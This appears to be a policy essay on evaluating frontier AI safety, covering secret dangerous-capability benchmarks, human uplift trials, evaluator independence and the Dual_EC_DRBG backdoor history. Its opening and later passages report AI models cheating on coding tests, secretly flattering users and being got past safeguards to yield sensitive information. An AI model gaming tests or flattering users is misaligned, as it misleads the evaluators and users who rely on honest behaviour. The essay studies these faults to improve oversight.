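A few real cases exist, such as o4-mini, which cheated in the NIST centre's coding tests. An evaluator could borrow such models from their developers, give them to auditors without the transcripts that reveal the fault, and ask the auditors to predict what the models will do. There would be far too few models for a leaderboard, but a small sample can show that a method fails even when it cannot show that the method works. A tool that finds half of all such faults would miss five out of five only about 3% of the time. If the winner of a round on planted behaviours missed all five, the sponsor would have good reason to doubt that its score carried over to faults nobody had planted.

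## Capabilities too dangerous to benchmark in the open

Sheshadri and colleagues could release their 56 models and the training data because a chatbot that secretly flatters its users is of little use to a criminal. But if a test measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, its questions and answers might help that person too. The NIST centre evaluates such capabilities, and a sponsor would want to know which safety methods prevent their misuse. Yet much of the value of the NIST evaluator model comes from what evaluators publish.

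### What publication is for

NIST's evaluations have made much more public than a leaderboard. Researchers also got data, answer keys and descriptions of each other's systems, which have at least four uses:

- Outsiders can repeat the scoring and check the evaluator's work.
- They can find faulty items, as the many teams working on TREC's datasets did.
- They can train new systems on the released data, as TrojAI's performers did with the public models.
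- They can build on the results, because a score and a description of the method tell the next team what to try.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a question may reveal which step of a process is difficult, and the answer key may show how to get past it. A transcript in which a model answers correctly is as hazardous as the key. A score reveals much less, although an attacker might use it to choose a model.

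Withholding a benchmark therefore affects the four uses of publication to different degrees. Nobody can repeat the scoring or look for faults without the questions and the answer key. Releasing training data is the hardest use to preserve, because examples that teach a filter to recognise dangerous answers could also teach a model to give them. Researchers can mostly still build on the results, since a team can describe its safeguard and report its score without publishing any questions.

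The hazard also depends on the field. A working attack on a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once people have installed the fix, so an evaluator can often release a cybersecurity task after a delay. Cybench, one of the benchmarks the NIST centre searched for cheating, is already public. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen or a nerve agent does not become less dangerous in this way. For nuclear weapons, secrecy laws often determine what an evaluator can publish.

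### Hidden for a round or hidden for good

The NIST model has always included temporary secrecy. In TREC, the secrecy only has to last until teams submit their results, because nobody can fit a system to answers that appear after the deadline. Other researchers can then use the collection. AITE keeps its data hidden for longer because it tests each new model on the same questions.

If a test leaked from AITE, NIST could replace it at some expense, but a leak from a test of dangerous biology might help someone cause harm years later, and replacing the test would not undo that. The evaluator therefore has to limit who works on the test and where it runs, and can't release it to researchers when it is no longer needed. Because fewer people can check the test, errors that outsiders might have found within a year can last as long as the test does.

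### Proxy questions

One workaround is to test for harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which a group led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The group chose questions about knowledge related to the hazardous material and removed any it considered too sensitive to publish.

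WMDP keeps all four uses of publication. Anyone can download it, check the answers, score a model and compare the result with other people's. It is also designed for research on unlearning, which means further training a model to remove selected knowledge. NIST could easily run a round in which each performer tries to remove the hazardous knowledge from the same model. NIST would then score the results on WMDP, and on ordinary science questions to see what else the model had lost.

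A proxy measures the danger only indirectly. A model may have the background knowledge and still fail at the step that matters. A performer could also lower the WMDP score by removing only the knowledge the questions cover, leaving other dangerous knowledge in place. Public questions can also end up in training data. In its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the thing of interest or something related to it. If it is only related, they should use threat models and expert knowledge to support the connection.

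An evaluator with a private test of the dangerous capability could check how well the proxy tracks it by running both tests on the same models and publishing only how well the scores agree. The scores would probably agree somewhat anyway, because more capable models tend to do better on almost any test. Comparing one model's scores before and after unlearning is more useful. If its proxy score falls sharply but its private score barely changes, the proxy is a poor way to judge unlearning methods.

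### Private questions and expert baselines

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) keeps its realistic questions private. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full set of 322 questions and outscored 94% of the experts.

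Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and that a correct answer must identify all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with 4 statements and once in 1,024 with 10, compared with once in 4 on an ordinary four-option question. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

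Without the expert baseline, people who will never see the questions couldn't tell whether 43.8% is a good score. But o3 has had several successors, so these figures show only that a leading model had outperformed most specialists on this test by early 2025.

The experts' low average is also ambiguous, because the questions may be very hard or part of the answer key may be wrong. An outsider can't tell which by looking, but the model's score offers a partial check. If most of the key were wrong, a model that had never seen it would be unlikely to match it 44% of the time, since guessing would match it about 6% of the time at most. The key could still contain a good many errors.

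Private tests can still become shared standards. SecureBio reports that all the frontier developers have cited its benchmarks and evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks for major releases. But a test becomes less private as more developers hold copies of it. If a developer runs the test on its own model, outsiders also have to trust that none of the questions got into the training data.

NIST could deal with part of this by holding the questions and running every model itself, but it would still have to decide how to prompt the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do. This is usually the aim in a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will also try several prompts. The private record should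 include every prompt the evaluator tried, because otherwise nobody can later check whether one model got more help than another.

### What a redacted report can still disclose

In January 2026 the NIST centre released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that the aim is to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. The guide is voluntary, and the consultation closed on 31 March.

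Evaluators who keep their tests private can follow much of NIST's draft advice without revealing any questions. That includes the advice, summarised by Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, to state what they are measuring, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

The draft also suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). An evaluator can do this by question number, recording that a model got question 17 right without publishing the question. The statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend require little more than a table of these results, so outsiders could repeat that part of the analysis. They might also find faulty items. If weak models get a question right and strong ones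 consistently miss it, someone with access to the question should check the answer.

Transcripts are harder to reconcile with secrecy. The draft calls releasing them an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers want it to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents. In their example from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the models' most common violation, which the final accuracy scores did not reveal. In a test of dangerous biology, the most informative transcripts would often be the ones the evaluator most needs to withhold.

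Evaluators can at least be specific about what they leave out. SecureBio's principles for assessing models commit it to publishing its results, the tools and settings it used, and how far limited access to a model affected its judgement. SecureBio also says it will disclose which tests are private, shared with collaborators or public. Both commitments have exceptions for sensitive information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, covering what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions.

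SecureBio also shows its reports to developers in advance so they can mark confidential business information for removal. Readers then can't tell whether information was removed to protect the public or a company's commercial interests. If NIST published reports of this kind, it could label every redaction with the reason for it, which would take almost no effort and reveal very little.

### Testing without sharing secrets

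During the test, the developer does not want to give the evaluator the model's weights, but an evaluator who sends hazardous questions to the developer's servers can't be sure that nobody will keep a copy.

In March 2026 the NIST centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing across organisations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes joint research on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and says the work will use OpenMined's PySyft software. It gives the aims of the research but no results.

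There are several ways to arrange such an evaluation. The simplest is for one side to keep its data and run a program that the other side has written, after checking what the program will send back. This protects the data but not the program. A more ambitious arrangement uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read:

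1. The two sides agree on a scoring program, and the enclave provides cryptographic proof that it is running that program.
2. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and the developer sends in the encrypted model.
3. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the model and scores its answers.
4. Only the agreed output leaves the enclave, for example a total score with its margin of error.

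This would preserve the like-for-like comparison at the centre of the NIST model without requiring either side to trust the other with its secrets. But outsiders still could not check the questions, and the evaluator may find it harder to spot errors. An enclave that releases only a score would have hidden the transcripts that revealed cheating in CAISI's tests. The evaluator would probably need to keep the transcripts, and the developer would have to accept that they reveal a lot about its model's behaviour.

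### Measuring what people can do

All these tests measure what a model knows or does by itself. For a danger that depends on people, a more useful measure is uplift, which is how much better they perform a harmful task with the model than without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues observe in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about how to deploy and govern frontier AI.

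An uplift study usually borrows the design of a medical trial. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI, while the control group has only the tools people would otherwise use, usually internet search. Random assignment prevents the researchers from putting the most talented people in one group, and the control group shows how many would have succeeded without AI. The researchers choose a measurable outcome in advance, and ideally the person judging the results does not know which participants could use AI.

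Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using language models. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

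Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. With so few successes, this is weak evidence for or against uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because a person has to complete the early steps to reach the later ones. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the low completion rates. They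 estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why uplift trials are slow and small

The trial was too small, even though participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. By the same method, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group.

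It is easy to plan such a trial badly because nobody knows beforehand how hard a task will be for novices. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher completion rates than the trial found. The models changed during the trial, as GPT-5 arrived in its last weeks, and the results did not appear until six months after it ended.

Trials that use only questions and computer tasks are much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline.

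The design was looser than in the laboratory trial. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Some participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the benchmarks. Neither problem seems likely to explain a fourfold difference, but the estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

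Both trials used models from about the same period, so better AI is unlikely to explain why one found a large effect and the other a modest, uncertain one. The difference in tasks is a more plausible reason. A language model can often answer a written question, and models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. In the laboratory, people also had to handle equipment and notice when something was going wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high score on the VCT is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many novices could do the laboratory work.

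The laboratory result may understate how much models could help an attacker. Its participants were beginners using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The effect could be larger with more practised users, better tools or a different kind of attacker, such as a trained biologist stuck on one step.

Developers have acted on much smaller trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own tests found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. A developer may reasonably add safeguards on weak evidence, because waiting for proof could be worse, but a sponsor can't use such evidence to rank research teams.

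Suppose that five performers have each built a safeguard, and the sponsor wants to know which one reduces uplift the most. The trial needs one group for each safeguard and another for the unprotected model. With 350 people in each group, 2,100 people would have to work in laboratories for eight weeks, and the trial would need more people if the safeguards had similar effects. NIST could not run a trial like this every year. It could rank the safeguards with a cheaper test and run an occasional trial to check that the test predicts what people can do.

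Uplift trials do have one advantage for publication, because they can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Hong and colleagues did this, so they could describe their tasks, success criteria and statistics in enough detail for other researchers to find faults in the design and, with enough money, repeat the trial. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risks and authorised publication.

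The NIST centre is now working on guidance for such studies, and on 24 November 2026 it released an initial draft of NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST lists the draft as *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" means AI. The draft fills a gap, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves human uplift studies out of its guidance, and AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 and may still revise the draft, so it is not yet a settled standard for a research programme.

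### How much secrecy is justified

The main argument against keeping benchmarks secret is that errors go unnoticed. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench had distorted their measurements of how well agents know when they are likely to fail. When they used only tasks with verified answers, these scores improved for almost every agent. They could find the problem because the benchmark was open. Private tests have faults too, and CAISI found the loopholes in its version of CVE-Bench only after deciding to look for them.

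Outsiders also have to take a score from a secret test on trust. A company that disputes a bad result can't show that a question was faulty, and a rival research team can't show that a good result was a fluke. The score's credibility depends on the evaluator's reputation, which common tasks were supposed to make less important.

The main argument for secrecy is that publication is irreversible. Nobody has measured how much a published set of hazardous questions would help an attacker, and a direct experiment would be hard to justify. The available evidence suggests it might not help a novice much. Even the leading language models of 2025 made no clear difference to how many people finished the core laboratory tasks, and a list of questions is much less help than a model that answers them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information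 from models despite their safeguards. If people can already get the answers from models, keeping a test secret protects less than it seems to.

This does not settle the matter for skilled attackers. A specialist might need only one answer, and an expert's solution to a practical problem may not be written down anywhere else. A large set of automatically graded questions would also help someone train a model to be dangerous. Permanent secrecy therefore seems justified for detailed biology and chemistry questions and answers, but is harder to defend for scores, statistical methods or old cybersecurity tasks.

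The evaluator can also reduce how much people have to take on trust. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign participants using NIST's Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers, at times fixed in advance, so an auditor can check that nobody rigged the groups. NIST could do something similar for a secret test by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answer key before a round. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the contents but would later prove that nobody had changed them.

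A fingerprint can't show that the questions were good. To check that, NIST would need specialists from outside the programme to read the test, answer a sample of the questions without the key, and publish how often their answers differed from it. They would have to keep the contents secret, and there may be few people with the right expertise and no connection to the test's creators, the performers or the developers. But even a small group could catch the kind of error that many teams used to find in TREC's public data.

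## Secret sponsors, borrowed models and the evaluator's independence

Specialists who check a secret test are useful only if they can report bad news about it, and the same is true of the evaluator who runs it. People who call an evaluator independent can mean three different things:

- Independence from the teams under evaluation: they can't influence the test, and can't withdraw when they expect a bad score.
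- Independence from the sponsor: the agency that pays can't change the metric or bury the result because it dislikes the answer.
- Independence from any stake in the result: the evaluator has no product, policy or reputation that would benefit from a particular score.

An evaluator can have one of these without the others. For example, a laboratory that sells no AI products has no stake in how a model scores but may still need the developer's permission to test it.

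### What the older programmes provided

DARPA and IARPA contracts required performers to take part in the evaluation as a condition of funding, so a team that expected to do badly still had to submit its system. In TrojAI, NIST also ran the software on its own machines, which left performers little room to influence the result.

NIST was never fully independent of its sponsors, since they paid for the evaluations and chose the tasks. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, so a programme manager at DARPA could not give its scientists orders. DARPA also had a good reason to want honest scores. It funded GALE because military personnel needed translations, and an inflated score would have left them with a system that didn't work. The programme's purpose was public, so anyone could judge whether counting an editor's corrections to the translations was a sensible measure of progress.

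NIST had little stake in the result because it didn't build translation systems or use them in the field, and it would have done its job even if every team had failed.

The TrojAI report is good evidence that an evaluator can publish a research programme's failures even when the sponsor is an intelligence agency. IARPA paid for the detectors, and the public can read where they failed.

### Sponsors who also want the capability

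Sponsors find it harder to be neutral about frontier safety research, because an agency that defends against a capability may also want to use it. By law, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, both intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. If an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, the people who protect networks want it fixed, but those who break into networks may want to keep it secret.

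The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, openly wants AI for its own use. In November 2026 it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley on the office's mission to use the technology to secure "decisive military superiority across every domain". The office supports Maven, the military's system for analysing battlefield data, and is responsible for getting AI tools to soldiers quickly.

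This interest has already affected what a developer could do with a model. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had shared it with 50 organisations so that they could fix their software, and wanted to add another 70. The White House objected on national security grounds, but it was also acting partly as a customer, because it doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government.

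A conflict like this could affect a research programme without anybody falsifying a score. Suppose a sponsor wants methods that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. One performer trains the model to refuse, and another removes its knowledge of cyberattacks so thoroughly that it is hard to restore. If the sponsor also hopes to use the model for its own attacks, it may prefer refusal, because it can ask the developer for a version that does not refuse. It could then choose a metric that counts refusals and never tests whether the knowledge is still there. The scores would be accurate, but the metric would favour the first performer for a reason neither performer knew.

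Classification makes this harder to notice. It can hide the questions, the results or the sponsor's reason for asking, and these do different amounts of damage:

- Hiding the questions changes least, because NIST has always hidden them during a round.
- If the results are secret too, performers without security clearances can't learn from one another, and outsiders can't check the scores.
- If the reason is secret, even a performer who sees every question and score can't tell whether the test measures the right thing.

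Wanting a capability does not always bias the measurement. An army that is about to rely on a model needs to know whether somebody has hidden a trojan in it, so it shares the researchers' interests. The conflict is much sharper for research on hacking or surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an executive order on testing models for cyber risks and a memorandum on using AI in national security, which President Trump signed within days of each other in June 2026. The memorandum bans unauthorised or unlawful surveillance with advanced AI, which at least acknowledges the risk, but the government still tests these models while being one of their most ambitious users.

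### Who tests what

In October 2024, a national security memorandum from President Biden's administration divided AI testing between civilian and classified testers. It gave voluntary, unclassified testing to what was then the US AI Safety Institute. It gave classified testing of cyber capabilities to the NSA, and classified testing for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The centre's present mandate still covers only unclassified evaluations. According to NIST, it also requires the centre to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on both methods and evaluations.

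In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce for this purpose. Its members come from those three departments and from Commerce, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, TRAINS is a rapid-response group supervised by the centre and has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use.

| Body | What it tests | What the public can see |
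|---|---|---|
| The NIST centre | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Some assessments and guidance on methods |
| TRAINS | The same risks, with experts from several agencies | Its membership, but not its benchmarks |
| NSA | Cyber capabilities | Very little, because its benchmark is classified |
| NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories | Nuclear and radiological risks | Occasional summaries |

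This division makes sense in principle, because the centre can talk to companies and publish, while the cleared agencies can use information that the centre can't put in an unclassified test. But a sponsor who wants to compare safety methods across all these risks would have to combine results from several agencies, and only some of those results could be public.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for an evaluator with security clearance, because a private company can't legally obtain the information it would need to test its own model thoroughly. In April 2024 Anthropic and NNSA began assessing whether Claude models could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. They then developed a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) reports that in early tests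 the classifier was 96% accurate at telling worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

NNSA and Anthropic worked around their secrecy problems with a list of indicators and hundreds of synthetic prompts. The indicators, which NNSA supplied, distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic built the classifier from the indicators and tested it on the synthetic prompts, so NNSA did not need to see what real users had written. In that test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

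These are good results, but the test was small. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, for example, a perfect record on them would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%, by the method used earlier for trojan detectors. Synthetic prompts may also be easier than real conversations. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A further check that looked at several conversations together cleared them.

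NNSA supplied knowledge that nobody else could have, and it has no products that compete with Anthropic's. But it helped design the classifier and then helped judge it, so it was partly evaluating its own work. Outsiders also can't check whether the indicators are right. An evaluation on the NIST model would need a second group of cleared experts, who had not worked on the classifier, to write new test prompts and run them on classifiers from several developers.

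### The generator with a back door

NIST has worked with a secretive partner before, and once it went badly wrong. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from NSA. It was much slower than the others, and its security depended on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number gives another point. This is easy to do, but working backwards from the two points to find the number is practically impossible.

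The generator has a secret internal state, s, and produces each block of output as follows:

1. It computes sQ and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It computes sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as its next state.

If P and Q are unrelated, the output reveals nothing useful about the next state. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can see one block of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover sQ. Multiplying it by d gives:

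d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The person checks the 65,536 guesses against the next block of output to find the right one, and can then predict all the generator's later output, including other people's encryption keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, demonstrated this at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door, and could not have proved it, because only the person who chose the points could know whether anyone had a record of d. NIST left the method in the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised people that month to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later removed it from the standard.

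A sponsor that leaves a weakness in place for its own use can't be sure that nobody else will use it. Somebody other than NSA may also have benefited from the weakness in Dual EC. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that an intruder had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of the generator. Whoever knew the secret number for the new point could have read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private.

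NIST asked an advisory committee to review how it develops cryptographic standards. The committee brought in outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, and reported in July 2014. Its main conclusion was that NIST had relied too much on NSA's expertise and had too few cryptographers of its own. US law requires NIST to consult NSA on such standards, so the committee did not ask it to stop. It recommended that NIST explain its decisions more openly and hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST's revised process, published in 2016, requires it to document other agencies' contributions.

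NIST had no product to sell and nothing to gain from a weak generator, but it lacked the expertise, or the confidence, to overrule an adviser that had an interest in the result. A civilian evaluator of AI models could end up in the same position if cleared agencies write the hardest tests and the evaluator can't examine them properly.

The affair concerned a standard rather than a test of research teams, and no comparable failure has come to light in the programmes NIST evaluated for DARPA and IARPA. It also shows the value of publication, because Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness by reading the published standard. But publication was slow to help, since NIST issued its warning six years after their demonstration.

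### The curve seeds

NSA also supplied numbers for another NIST standard, and here the suspicion was probably wrong. ECDSA is a widely used method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST adopted it in 2000 with a list of recommended elliptic curves. For each curve, a hash function unpredictably scrambles a long number called a seed, and the result is used to calculate a coefficient in the curve's equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that NSA provided the seeds without saying where they came from.

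The hash prevents anyone from choosing a coefficient directly, but not from trying one seed after another. If NSA had secretly known how to break one curve in a billion, it could have tested about a billion seeds until it found a weak one, and the published seed would have looked like any other. TWiT.tv's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026) describes how the news about NSA's weakened random number generator made people more suspicious of the seeds. The best-known innocent explanation was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at NSA for many years, had made the seeds by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Solinas could not remember the exact words, and nobody who tried to guess them succeeded.

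In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the answer in under half an hour. Owen (2026) reports in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that the seeds for NIST's five main curves of one type came from lrand48, a random number generator included with ordinary programming tools in the 1990s. NSA had started it from the computer's clock. Anyone can now enter the right time and get the same seeds. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, did this and confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

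This leaves far less room to search for a weak curve, so a back door is much less likely. If someone could start from any of the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year and had to take the first usable curve each time, the chance of finding a one-in-a-billion weak curve would be only about 3%. The chance would be higher if weak curves were more common or if the person could skip some usable ones. Owen notes that nobody has explained why NSA skipped some viable candidates, or where one of the other seeds came from. These gaps leave some doubt, but the numbers that worried cryptographers for over twenty years now have a simple, ordinary explanation.

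NSA could have prevented nearly all of this by writing down how it made the seeds, which would not have revealed any secret. An evaluator can avoid the same mistake by recording how it chose a test's items and scoring rules, and publishing that record even when the items have to stay secret. Any random choice should use a public source of randomness, such as NIST's Randomness Beacon, which Hong and colleagues used.

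### Models on loan

DARPA and IARPA could make their performers take part in evaluations because they were paying them. They can't do the same with the companies that build frontier models, which earn their money elsewhere and lend their models voluntarily. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and that CAISI had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

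Some of the terms are better than an ordinary customer would get. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the companies agreed to provide models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The government has not published the agreements' details, so a research team can't tell whether a company may withdraw a model halfway through a round or see a bad result before publication. If one team had access to a model for three months and another had it for one month, NIST could not fairly compare their scores. A sponsor could fix this by paying developers for access for the whole round, under a contract with the same terms for every performer.

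The executive order of June 2026 added a separate, more secretive system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives three agencies 60 days to design it: the Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, but NIST is not in charge of any part of it. The system has two main parts:

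- A classified benchmarking process measures models' cyber capabilities. NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps to choose those partners.

The order also rules out a licensing requirement. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so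 the department that borrows a company's model can also take its products off the market. Companies may therefore be more willing to sign agreements but less willing to volunteer bad news about their models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

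That would provide real independence from the companies but less from the sponsor, since many of these centres depend on Defense Department contracts and would be checking a Defense Department agency's work. The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. That part seems easier to defend because it needs no secret information.

### A framework nobody can read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments for models not yet released to the public. Two days after the deadline, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

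Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the case from the plaintiff's side. In September the two sides narrowed the request to the framework, the companies' terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal basis for it all.

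In its reply of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the records is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for it covering classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal communications. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

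The benchmark's questions may describe working attacks, which is a good reason to keep them secret. It is much harder to see how the names of the trusted partners or the legal basis would help an attacker. The seven-page framework is also too short to contain many test questions. It probably describes procedures, which the public needs to know to judge whether the evaluation is fair. If a sponsor ran a research programme on these terms, performers would be working towards a threshold they could not see, set by an agency that would not explain its reasons.

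### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside assessors access on their own terms. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set range of work.

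| Assessor | Source of access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's invitation | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| The NIST centre | Voluntary agreements with five developers | The terms are not public |
| NSA and other agencies under the June 2026 order | Voluntary framework | The benchmark is classified, and agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |

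METR's terms at Anthropic look slightly stronger on paper, because Anthropic has promised to keep its redactions narrow and has not announced any power to delay a report. Much depends on how the companies use these powers. Redacting one embarrassing paragraph as confidential can harm a report more than delaying the whole report by a month. METR's terms are also not typical, because Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

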